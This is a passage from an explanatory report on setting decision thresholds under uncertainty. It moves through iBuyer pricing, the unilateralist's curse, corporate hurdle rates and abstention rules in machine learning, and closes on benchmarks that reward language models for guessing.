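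The two causes need different corrections. Deducting the same percentage from every offer would correct a market-wide forecast that was too high, but it would worsen adverse selection if it mainly drove away owners of sound homes.

Opendoor, another iBuyer, blamed this effect for its poor results. It had widened its spreads to reduce risk, and Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) shows that it bought 1,169 homes that quarter, down from 3,504 a year earlier. Its profit margin before overheads fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. In Opendoor's *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, argued that only people who know something bad about their home accept a very low offer. The company narrowed its spreads and began rebuilding its inspection process.

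The results so far don't settle whether Nejatian was right. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) reports that purchases rose 45% from the previous quarter and describes the company's performance as among the strongest in its history. But the company was still losing money in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Another explanation for the earlier fall in margins is that Opendoor was left with older stock when it slowed its buying. The share of its listed homes that had been on the market for more than 120 days rose from 23% to 51%. Because the company changed its spreads and its inspections together, even a clear recovery would not show which change had worked.

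### Groups in which any member can act

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many others could have done so earlier and hadn't, but one person's favourable estimate was enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the **unilateralist's curse**. If each member of a group can take an action alone and acts on their own estimate, the group will act too often, even if every member wants only the common good and has unbiased estimates.

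Suppose an initiative has a true value of V, and N people estimate it with independent errors. If each acts on any positive estimate, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(−V) is the probability that one person's error is too small to make the estimate positive. For an initiative worth −1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single person goes ahead 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody does is about 50%.

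Each person should therefore ask what the initiative is worth if nobody else thinks it is worth doing, because their own decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when true values and errors both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best common threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. The table also gives the threshold for ten people and the group's average gain per initiative.

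| People able to act | Best threshold | Gain with a threshold of 0 | Gain with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.282 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.233 | 0.327 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.144 | 0.345 |

With a threshold of zero, ten people do about half as well as one. With the right threshold they do better than one, because more people are looking for the rare initiative that is clearly worthwhile. But the right threshold depends on how many others could act, which people often don't know. It also depends on whether their errors are independent. If everyone relies on the same faulty report, they all make the same error, and each should use the threshold that would be right for one person acting alone.

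A group can avoid these calculations by agreeing on who decides. In simulations with five people, Bostrom and colleagues found that a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value. Even letting the tallest person decide did nearly as well as the best threshold. As a real example, they cite American microbiologists, who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

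If any member can instead block an action, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group does too little. Members should then require stronger evidence before vetoing.

The main objection is that deference can also block good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of deference might not have improved history overall, but reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggest that the vote could include people who are affected by an action but can't take it, which might have favoured Ellsberg. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats their concession about history as a serious weakness in their case.

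Their strongest reply is that other pressures, such as fear of authority, may already have made people too reluctant to act alone. The curse would then have moved the number of unilateral actions closer to the right level. This defends the theory but weakens the practical advice, since someone whose colleagues are already too deferential would overcorrect by raising the threshold again. The table also assumes that initiatives have zero value on average. If most initiatives that people seriously consider are beneficial, the best threshold is lower.

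### People who adapt to the threshold

Applicants who know the threshold can change what the decision maker sees. A job seeker may embellish a CV to pass a software filter, and a manager may pad a forecast to get a project approved. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, studied whether abstention helps against this. In their model, the decision maker announces a rule, and applicants then decide whether to inflate their scores but can't improve their actual qualifications.

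In the main example, true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and applicants with scores above zero are qualified. The cost of inflating a score rises with the square of the increase. Let K be the largest increase worth making to get accepted. If the decision maker accepts every score of at least zero, all unqualified applicants within K of zero inflate their scores and get in. With K = 1, that is a quarter of all applicants.

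Now suppose the decision maker sends every case with a score between −1 and 1 to manual review. An applicant then needs a score of 1 to be accepted. No unqualified applicant finds it worthwhile to inflate their score that far, so they stop inflating. If a review adds 0.3 times as much loss as a wrong decision, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075.

However, qualified applicants with true scores between 0 and 1 must now inflate their scores to 1, and they inflate by the same total amount as unqualified applicants did before. On average, this uses up a third of what acceptance is worth to them.

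When scores are easy to inflate, the option to abstain can increase inflation among unqualified applicants. With K = 3 and the same review cost, the best rule is to accept only a score of 2. Half as many unqualified applicants get through, but each must inflate their score much further, so their total inflation rises by 25%. The decision maker is still better off, with an average loss of 0.325 instead of 0.5. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the option to abstain never hurts a decision maker who uses it optimally, because they can choose never to abstain.

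The benefit in this example comes from the higher bar for acceptance, and the manual review adds only cost. Alkarmi and colleagues keep the original dividing line at zero and change only the range in which the decision maker abstains. With K = 1, moving the line to 1 and rejecting everyone below it would produce no wrong decisions, because every qualified applicant would find it worthwhile to reach 1 and no unqualified applicant would. The right margin here equals K, the amount by which applicants are willing to inflate their scores. A margin based on measurement error would be zero, because the scores are perfectly accurate until applicants change them.

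## Hurdle rates in company investment

In large companies, managers forecast how much a project will earn, and senior executives approve it only if the forecast return reaches a minimum, the **hurdle rate**. In most of these companies, some managers inflate their forecasts to get projects approved. Companies often set the hurdle rate above their cost of capital. This margin may correct for forecasts that are too high, but companies also have reasons for it unrelated to forecasting errors.

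### One project and two rates

A company's *cost of capital* is the average return that its lenders and shareholders could earn on other investments of similar risk. Suppose it is 8% a year, and a manager proposes a machine that costs $1 million and would save $180,000 a year for ten years. At 8%, a dollar received in one year is worth 1/1.08 dollars today, a dollar received in two years is worth 1/1.08², and so on. The ten years of savings are worth $1,208,000 today. Subtracting the machine's price leaves a *net present value* of $208,000. Because this is positive, the textbook advice is to buy it.

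At a hurdle rate of 15%, the same savings are worth $903,000 and the company rejects the machine. The machine returns 12.4% a year, which is more than the money costs but less than the company requires. It breaks even if it saves $149,000 a year, but the company buys it only if the forecast is at least $199,000. The hurdle rate therefore creates a margin of $50,000 a year, or about a third of the break-even amount.

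The margin grows with the time until the money arrives. The table shows the payoff that each dollar invested must bring.

| Years until the payoff | Needed at 8% | Needed at 15% | Extra required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.08 | $1.15 | 6% |
| 5 | $1.47 | $2.01 | 37% |
| 10 | $2.16 | $4.05 | 87% |
| 20 | $4.66 | $16.37 | 251% |

This pattern suits forecasts whose errors compound, such as one that overstates a product's growth every year. It doesn't suit a 20-year lease to a government department, where the last payments are distant but fairly certain. It also doesn't help when a builder's quote for a new kind of plant is far too low, because the company pays that bill at the start, when discounting has no effect. A higher rate can also make a bad project look better. If a mine will need a $1 million clean-up in 20 years, the present value of that cost is $215,000 at 8% but only $61,000 at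 15%.

### How far hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, wrote to 4,600 chief financial officers of US companies in 2003 and received 127 replies. They avoided terms such as "cost of capital" so that people wouldn't just give the textbook answer. Most respondents identified their company, so the researchers could calculate the cost of capital for 93 companies from market data. The average hurdle rate was 14.8%, and about half of it was a premium over the cost of capital. Yet 72% of those who said what their hurdle rate represented called it their cost of capital.

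That mismatch makes newer surveys harder to interpret. AFP, an association of finance professionals, reports in *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026) that 62% of organisations use their calculated cost of capital as the hurdle rate and 38% set it higher. *Project Development with Delegated Bargaining*, by Barry, Carlin and colleagues, draws on surveys in which nearly 80% of chief financial officers report a raised hurdle rate. Some of the organisations in AFP's 62% may include a margin in the figure they call their cost of capital.

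The largest set of data on corporate hurdle rates comes from conference calls with investors. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) had a team read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from 2002 to 2021, and collected hurdle rates from 1,284 companies. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, while the average cost of capital that companies reported was 8.4%. But many companies leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to cover them. Where the forecasts clearly included all these costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%.

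So roughly four points of the seven-point gap cover a real cost, which raises the break-even point, and only about three are left as a possible margin. This split is rough because it comes from comparing different companies. *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered* (Wood, 2026) gives figures that Huber supplied for the companies whose forecasts include all overheads. Their median gap is two points, and at least a tenth of them have no gap.

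The gap has also widened because companies are slow to adjust their hurdle rates, not because they decided that forecasts had become less reliable. Gormsen and Huber find that when a company's cost of capital changes by one percentage point, its hurdle rate barely changes within two years and moves by only a quarter of a point after three or four. As capital became cheaper between 2002 and 2021, the average gap at US companies grew by about 2.5 points. Under the earlier margin formula, the margin should have narrowed, because cheaper capital improves the average proposal relative to break-even.

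### Four reasons for a premium

| Reason | What the extra return pays for | Where the premium should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are too high | Errors in the estimates | Companies with noisy or inflated forecasts |
| Waiting has value | Giving up the chance to decide later | Uncertain projects that are hard to reverse |
| Capital or managers are scarce | Crowding out a better project | Companies with more good projects than they can carry out |
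| Bargaining | Nothing, if suppliers lower their prices | Companies in a weak bargaining position |

A company may set a higher hurdle rate because its forecasts tend to be too high, because waiting has value, or because resources are scarce. Only the first reason makes the higher rate a margin against estimation error, since the other two would justify it even if every forecast were perfect.

### The value of waiting

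Suppose a plant costs 100 and is worth 110 today. In a year it will be worth either 150 or 70, with equal probability. Building now gains 10. A company that waits will build only if the value rises, so it gains 50 half the time, or 25 on average. At a discount rate of 5%, that average gain is worth 23.8 today. The company should wait, even though the estimate of 110 is exactly right.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the problem for a value that changes continuously, and Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, give a short derivation. Let C be the cost of a project and V its current value, which rises and falls by random percentages. The company invests when the value reaches a threshold V*. It then gains V* − C, but it may have to wait a long time. Averaged over the possible waiting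 times, a dollar received at that moment is worth (V/V*)^β today, so the policy is worth

(V/V*)^β × (V* − C).

Raising the threshold by 1% increases the eventual gain by 1% of V*, but it also reduces the discount factor by about β%. The two effects balance when V* = β(V* − C), which gives

V* = C × β/(β − 1).

If the project's value has no expected growth, β is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) = ρ, where σ is the volatility of the value and ρ is the discount rate. With a volatility of 20% a year and a discount rate of 5%, β is 2.16, and the company should invest only when the project is worth at least 86% more than it costs. The required excess is 37% at a volatility of 10%, and 150% at 30%.

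For a project with a steady, perpetual expected income, an excess of 86% means requiring an initial return of 9.3% instead of 5%. The value of waiting alone could therefore explain a premium of more than four points. But this assumes the opportunity will still be there later. If a rival had a 10% chance each year of making the project worthless, the required excess would fall from 86% to 44%. If the company could always recover the full cost, it would gain nothing by waiting.

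### Evidence for the different reasons

Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan found that the standard asset-pricing model, which bases the cost of capital on a company's exposure to the stock market, explained only 10% of the variation in hurdle rates. Proxies for the value of waiting explained 35%. These included cash holdings, sales growth per employee, and how unpredictable returns were in the company's industry.

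The proxies fit other explanations too. A company in an unpredictable industry gains more from waiting, but its forecasts are probably noisier, so it also needs a larger margin against error. Fast growth per employee may indicate valuable future projects or overstretched managers. *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* (Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the research, puts more emphasis on managers, arguing that companies with plenty of capital but too few qualified people turn down profitable projects to keep room for better ones.

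The 2011 paper also reports evidence against a correction for optimism. After accounting for the cost of capital and the proxies, the researchers found no statistically significant premium common to all companies. But this test could miss a correction that varies between companies. If fast-growing companies make the most optimistic forecasts and correct for that optimism, the correction would look like a premium for waiting.

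Gormsen and Huber followed the same companies over time and found that when a company's risk rose, its gap widened more if its assets were hard to resell, as the theory of waiting predicts. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, but it doesn't rule out that the gap is a margin against error, because a mistaken investment also costs more when the assets are hard to resell.

Studies disagree on whether companies short of capital set higher hurdle rates relative to their cost of capital. Mante (2017), in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, a summary of the 2016 paper, reports that the companies with the largest premiums generally held a lot of cash, while financially constrained ones stayed closer to their cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps at constrained companies. Wood suggests that a company with healthy finances may still set a high hurdle rate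 because it lacks the money for all its good projects. A well-run company knows how much it can borrow and how much profit it can retain, and it keeps a cash reserve for surprises, so it may never look short of cash. Wood's evidence is mostly indirect, such as the observation that hurdle rates adjust about as slowly as corporate bonds mature.

Managers more often mention discipline. Gormsen and Huber found that, of the companies that explained on a call why their hurdle rate was high or stable, 59% said it helped create value for shareholders. Companies facing little competition had larger gaps, perhaps because missing profitable projects hurts them less. Lower hurdle rates would lead to more profitable investment if these managers are mistaken, but if Wood is right, pressing companies to lower them would make some commit to more projects than they can finance. Neither view explains much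 yet, since by Wood's account market power, risk and financial constraints together explain less than a tenth of the differences in the gap between companies.

Bargaining works differently because it can change what a project costs. In Rice Business' *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?*, the finance researcher John Barry calls the hurdle rate a "line in the sand" that managers can point to in negotiations. In the machine example, the buyer could tell the supplier that the project won't clear the hurdle rate unless the price drops by $97,000. If the supplier agrees, the buyer's gain rises from $208,000 to about $304,000, but if the supplier refuses, the buyer loses the whole gain. Holding out therefore raises the buyer's expected gain only if the supplier agrees more than about 68% of the time.

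Barry and colleagues found that companies with less bargaining power were more likely to raise their hurdle rates. Neither forecasting errors nor the value of waiting obviously explains this pattern. Their model also implies that a high rate helps in negotiations whatever the company's reason for choosing it, so a bargaining benefit doesn't show that the company set the rate for that purpose.

### Forecasts written to clear the bar

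Managers who sponsor projects usually know the hurdle rate, and they can raise their sales forecasts until the projected return exceeds it. A higher rate would correct for this if they all exaggerated by the same amount. But some exaggerate more than others, so a single rate favours their projects.

Suppose the true returns on projects of equal size are spread evenly between 0% and 16%, and the cost of capital is 8%. Half the sponsors forecast accurately, and the other half will inflate their forecasts by up to 8 percentage points if that gets a project approved. The last column shows the average return above the cost of capital per proposal, in percentage points, counting rejected projects as zero.

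| Hurdle rate | Accurate sponsors' projects accepted | Bold sponsors' projects accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 12% | 25% | 75% | 1.5 |
| 16% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 8% for accurate sponsors, 16% for bold ones | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

The best single rate is 12%, but three-quarters of the projects that clear it come from bold sponsors, and a third of those earn less than the cost of capital. Half of the worthwhile projects from accurate sponsors fall short of it. An accurate sponsor who sees this has a reason to start exaggerating.

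Hurdle rates still seem to matter when project sponsors pad their forecasts. Gormsen and Huber found 211 cases in which a company mentioned both its hurdle rate and the realised return on a specific project. Companies with a hurdle rate one percentage point higher reported returns 1.26 percentage points higher on average. If sponsors could write whatever forecast the rate required, returns would not rise with the rate. However, managers chose which projects to mention, and companies with better opportunities may set higher rates.

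### Adjusting forecasts by the sponsor's record

The last row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to judge each sponsor's forecasts by how the earlier ones turned out. Suppose accepted projects across a company earn 10% less than forecast on average, and one sponsor's last four earned 24% less. Part of the difference is probably bad luck, so the company should shrink the sponsor's record toward the company average. If sponsors' usual shortfalls have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and the results of individual projects vary around them by 20, the weight on the sponsor's own record is

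8² / (8² + 20²/4) = 0.39.

The company should therefore cut the sponsor's next forecast by about 15% (10 + 0.39 × 14). If this sponsor had proposed the machine, the forecast saving would fall from $180,000 to $153,000 a year, still just above the break-even amount of $149,000.

A company should compare each sponsor's shortfall with the company average, because selection makes even an honest sponsor's accepted projects fall short of their forecasts on average. Once the company has adjusted the forecasts, it should remove any allowance for optimism from the hurdle rate, or it will correct for the same error twice.

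A written record also guards against distorted memories. Hornung, Luther and Schuster (2016), in *Retrievability Bias in Explaining the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle*, argue that managers may set hurdle rates too high because failures come to mind easily. In their example, a project fails because of an unlikely event, such as a fire, and the manager then overestimates the risk of similar projects. They support the argument with this example and general research on memory, but not with data on companies' hurdle rates.

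A sponsor who expects the company to cut a forecast by 15% can cancel the adjustment by adding 18% beforehand. The inflation will eventually show up in the record, but on a ten-year project the sponsor may have changed jobs by then. The method should work best for short projects, or when the record belongs to a department that will still be there when the results arrive. For longer projects, a company can have someone with no stake in approval prepare the forecast, or write the promised savings into the sponsor's future budgets.

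A company can test the adjustment by calculating it from older projects and applying it to the forecasts for later ones. If the adjusted forecasts aren't closer to the results than the original ones, sponsors' past errors are little help in predicting their future ones. The audit of past decisions described earlier supplies the necessary records.

### Raising the rate or cutting the forecast

Hornung and colleagues argue that when forecasts are exaggerated, reducing the forecast income is more direct than raising the hurdle rate, and avoids a correction that compounds over time. Suppose the cost of capital is 8% and annual savings average 15% less than forecast for every kind of machine. To have the same effect as cutting the forecasts by 15%, the hurdle rate would have to be 17.5% for a machine that lasts three years, 11.8% for one that lasts ten and 9.8% for one that lasts thirty. A single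 rate of 11.8% would be too lenient on the three-year machine and too strict on the thirty-year one.

Companies account for uncertainty both by adjusting projected cash flows and by raising the hurdle rate. In AFP's survey, 63% of respondents examined pessimistic scenarios, 52% built financial cushions into their projections and 48% raised the hurdle rate. At least 11% must therefore combine pessimistic scenarios with a higher rate, and they risk counting the same uncertainty twice. One finance leader told AFP that adjusting cash flows makes the sources of risk visible and keeps projects comparable. Another preferred raising the rate for new products because this method is easier to apply. The survey did not measure how well these methods work.

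A higher hurdle rate is the better tool when capital is scarce, because the company gives up another year's return elsewhere for each year its money is tied up. It also suits bargaining, where a simple, fixed number is easier to defend. If managers' time is scarce, the company should charge projects for the hours they need, since a small project can take as much attention as a large one. To account for the value of waiting, the company can require a project to be worth a set multiple of its cost.

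In 2003, the British Treasury separated the correction for optimism from the discount rate for public projects. It lowered the standard rate from 6% to 3.5% a year above inflation and told departments to adjust their cost and benefit estimates explicitly for optimism.

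## Abstention in machine learning

Just as a company can turn down a project, a program that classifies images or answers questions can decline a case by passing it to a person, requesting another test or replying "I don't know". The estimate is the program's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its answer being right, and the threshold is the lowest confidence at which it answers.

### Chow's rule

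Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The program should therefore answer if 1 − p is no more than d, which means

p ≥ 1 − d.

*Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow and interprets d as the largest tolerable chance of error. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer is right at least half the time, so a program should never abstain if d is above one half. With ten possible answers, the best guess may have only a 10% chance of being right, so abstaining can make sense for any d up to 0.9. Answering and abstaining are equally good when the best answer has a 1 − d chance of being right, and a program with accurate probabilities needs no margin above that.

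For example, a post office machine reads the addresses on 1,000 letters. Sending a letter to the wrong place costs $1, and having a clerk read the address costs 10 cents. The machine should therefore sort a letter only if its reading is at least 90% likely to be right. The machine's confidence, which is accurate for now, is 99% for 600 letters, 95% for 200, 80% for 100 and 60% for the last 100.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors | Error rate of sorted letters | Total cost |
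|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | $46 |
| 95% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | $36 |
| 80% | 90% | 36 | 4.0% | $46 |
| 60% | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | $76 |

**Coverage** is the share of cases in which the program gives an answer. **Selective risk** is the error rate among those answers, and a **risk-coverage curve** plots selective risk against coverage. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the curve stays low until coverage is high.

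The tolerable error rate of 10% applies to each letter, but a manager could easily apply it to the average instead. The machine missorts only 7.6% of letters when it sorts everything, so that manager would dismiss the clerks and pay $76 instead of $36. For example, sorting the 100 letters with 80% confidence by machine saves $10 of clerks' time but adds 20 errors, which cost $20.

An organisation that can't set a penalty for abstaining can instead limit how often the machine abstains. Balsubramani proves that both approaches lead to the same set of best classifiers. If the clerks have time for 200 letters, the machine should give them the 200 it is least sure of. This is also the best choice for any penalty d between 0.05 and 0.2, so a limit on abstentions implies a rough penalty for them.

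### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A post office that doesn't trust the machine's stated confidence can choose the threshold with *held-out data*, letters with known addresses that the engineers did not use to train the machine. Suppose the office wants an error rate of at most 4% among the letters the machine sorts. It tests 1,000 held-out letters and happens to get the results in the table.

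With a threshold of 80%, the observed error rate is 4.0%, but the true rate could be higher if the machine made fewer errors than usual on the test by chance. The binomial distribution gives an upper limit, which is the true rate at which the machine would make so few errors in only 5% of tests. The limits for the first three thresholds are about 2.0%, 3.0% and 5.2%. The office therefore has to set the threshold at 95% and give up a tenth of its coverage to be confident of meeting the target. The earlier lower-bound rules put a confidence bound on the value of each option, whereas this method puts one on the error rate of the whole rule.

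Trying many thresholds and keeping the most lenient one that passes would bring back the selection problem, because one of them may pass by luck. The office can avoid this by listing the thresholds in advance, testing them from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. It can then choose a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

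Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of data. Even if the machine makes no mistakes in the test, it must sort 299 held-out letters to support an error limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out letters have correct labels, and that the held-out and future letters are drawn independently from the same population. In hiring, applicants who inflate their scores once they know the threshold would violate the second assumption. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all sorted letters, so the rate for handwritten ones could be far above 4%.

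### Why confident answers are often overconfident

Chow's rule uses the true probability of being right, but a program has only an estimate of it. Suppose a program answers 800 questions. Its true chance of being right is 60% on half of them and 80% on the other half. Its stated confidence is accurate half the time, 20 points too high a quarter of the time and 20 points too low a quarter of the time.

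| Stated confidence | Questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60% |
| 60% | 300 | 67% |
| 80% | 300 | 73% |
| 100% | 100 | 80% |

The program's average confidence is 70%, and it gets 70% of the answers right, so its confidence would look accurate to anyone who compared only these averages.

If the penalty for abstaining is 0.25, Chow's rule requires a confidence of at least 75% to answer. The program then answers the 400 questions in the bottom two rows with an average confidence of 85%, but gets only 75% of them right. The total penalty for its 100 errors equals the penalty for abstaining on those 400 questions, so it does no better than a program that never answers. The threshold has selected overconfident answers, just as the factory manager's threshold selected overestimated projects.

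The share of correct answers rises by only a third as much as the stated confidence. The errors have a variance of 200 and the true chances a variance of 100, so the margin formula from earlier gives a threshold of 75 + (75 − 70) × 200/100, or 85%. With this threshold, the program answers only the last 100 questions and gets 80% right.

The developer could instead replace each stated confidence with the program's accuracy at that level on held-out data, and keep the threshold at 75%. A program whose stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level is *calibrated*, which is much stronger than matching on average. Chow's rule gives the lowest expected loss for a calibrated program that has no other information about each case.

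### New kinds of cases and neglected groups

Suppose the post office's mix of letters changes in December. Out of every 1,000 letters, only 200 now have a confidence of 99%, and 400 have 95%. If the machine is as accurate as before at each level, the threshold of 90% is still the cheapest. But the error rate among sorted letters rises from 2.0% to 3.7%, above the 3.0% limit that the test supported. A change in the mix can therefore invalidate an error-rate guarantee even when a threshold based on costs remains correct. If handwriting also makes the machine less accurate at the same stated confidence, neither the threshold nor the guarantee is reliable.

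Some evidence suggests that confidence estimates can still rank new kinds of cases well. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained small networks to estimate whether a language model would solve a maths problem. A network trained on school-level problems ranked competition problems almost as well as one trained on competition problems. Transfer in the other direction worked slightly less well. Both sets contain maths problems with checkable answers, so this is a fairly mild shift. Even with good ranking, the error rate can change between sets, as one of the language models solved 88% of the school problems but only 43% of the competition ones.

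Abstention can lower the average error rate while raising the error rate for a particular group. Suppose a program for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays has learned to rely on the chest drains doctors insert to treat them. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have an untreated collapse and therefore no drain. Because the drain is missing, the program often classifies their lungs as healthy with high confidence.

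| Patients | Error rate, answering every case | Share of cases with high confidence | Error rate, answering only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated collapse (100) | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| All others (900) | 8% | 67% | 2% |
| Everyone | 11.2% | 65% | 5.7% |

Abstaining on uncertain cases halves the overall error rate but raises it for the patients who most need a correct answer. The error rate rises in any group for which the model's confident answers are wrong more often than its uncertain ones. The overall risk-coverage curve doesn't show this, so the hospital needs a separate curve for each important group. These curves are hard to estimate for small groups. With 50 answered cases, an observed error rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

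Abstention can fail for a whole population if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy throughout it. Davidov and colleagues also asked language models whether they could solve each problem, and had them abstain on those where a "yes" seemed least likely. Accuracy on the remaining problems was often about the same as without abstention, or lower.

### Choosing the best of several options

Abstention can also help an experimenter trying to pick the best of several treatments or designs. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) studies an experimenter who takes T noisy measurements, choosing which option to measure next based on the results so far. At the end, the experimenter either names a winner or declares the result inconclusive. Naming an option that isn't the best is an *undetected error*. The experimenter may declare at most a share α of all experiments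 inconclusive.

If the experimenter must always name a winner, the chance of an error falls no faster than 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many measurements. If a small share of verdicts may be inconclusive, the lowest possible chance of an undetected error falls roughly as

exp(−α²T / 8κ²).

Here κ measures how common near-ties are. The chance that the two best options differ by less than a tiny amount ε is about κε.

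A rough calculation explains both results. When two options each receive half the measurements, and each measurement has variance 1, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 2/√T. The experimenter can't reliably separate options closer than that, and the share of experiments with options that close shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. An experimenter who can abstain uses the inconclusive verdicts on the experiments with the smallest gaps, which removes nearly all those with a gap below α/κ. At that gap, the chance of picking the wrong option falls roughly as exp(−(α/κ)²T/8), which is the formula above.

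The next table shows the chance of an undetected error for two options whose true values come from the same normal distribution with variance 1.

| Measurements | No abstention | 1% inconclusive | 5% inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.12% | about 1 in 90 million |

The exponential improvement appears only with enough data. With 100 measurements, abstaining in 5% of experiments prevents errors in about 2% of them, a modest benefit. Huang and colleagues prove the formula in the limit where the number of measurements first grows to infinity and the share of abstentions then shrinks to zero.

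They also assume that the experimenter knows the distributions from which the options' true values are drawn. The distributions must be continuous and the values independent. The main proof uses normal distributions, and an extension covers others, including yes-or-no outcomes. A company with records of many similar experiments might know the distributions well enough, but someone running a first experiment would not.

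The rate also improves only on average over many experiments. In a single experiment with a fixed gap between the best two options, the error already falls exponentially without abstention, and a limited right to abstain improves it only slightly. Near-ties alone make the average error fall slowly, and the right to abstain removes them.

Errors in near-ties usually do little harm. In the example with 10,000 measurements and no abstention, a wrongly chosen option is on average only about 0.013 standard deviations worse than the best one. Huang and colleagues note that the expected loss in value, unlike the chance of an error, falls in proportion to 1/T even when the experimenter must choose. Inconclusive verdicts are therefore most useful where any wrong verdict is harmful, such as in a published claim that one drug is better than another, and less useful to a company that only wants a good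 web page.

In simulations with five options, allowing 1%, 3% or 5% of verdicts to be inconclusive greatly reduced undetected errors. Huang and colleagues' method measures the current leader and its closest challenger equally often, and the other options less often. It made fewer undetected errors than sampling every option equally at every budget they tested.

Abstention can also reduce the data needed for training. In *active learning*, a program chooses which examples people should label. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) develops a method that needs exponentially fewer labels if the program may abstain for a controlled penalty. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed that few cases had almost equally likely labels.

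### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, and one reason may be how developers score them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

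They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a required confidence of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper misprints the second figure as 2.) This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t, because a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − t) points less than a right one, and abstaining scores 1 point less.

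OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table's last three columns apply different penalties to the paper's figures.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

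Without a penalty for wrong answers, the older o4-mini scores higher. It answered 51 more questions out of every 100 but got only two more right, so a penalty of about 0.04 would make the two models' scores equal. With a penalty of 1, even the more cautious model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because fewer than half of its answers were right. Neither model was responding to these penalties, so the scores don't show how well either would follow a stated threshold.

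Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state how confident a model should be before answering, as some school exams do. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model can score badly just because it answers as if the penalty were different. They also want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate test for false statements would have little influence. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error does in practice, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between uses.

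A model can follow a stated threshold only if it can estimate its own accuracy well. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI test in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their preferences can reward a plausible invention over admitting ignorance. An overconfident model would still answer too often even when wrong answers are penalised, but training it on penalised scores would push it towards caution.

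### Guessing rates in late 2026

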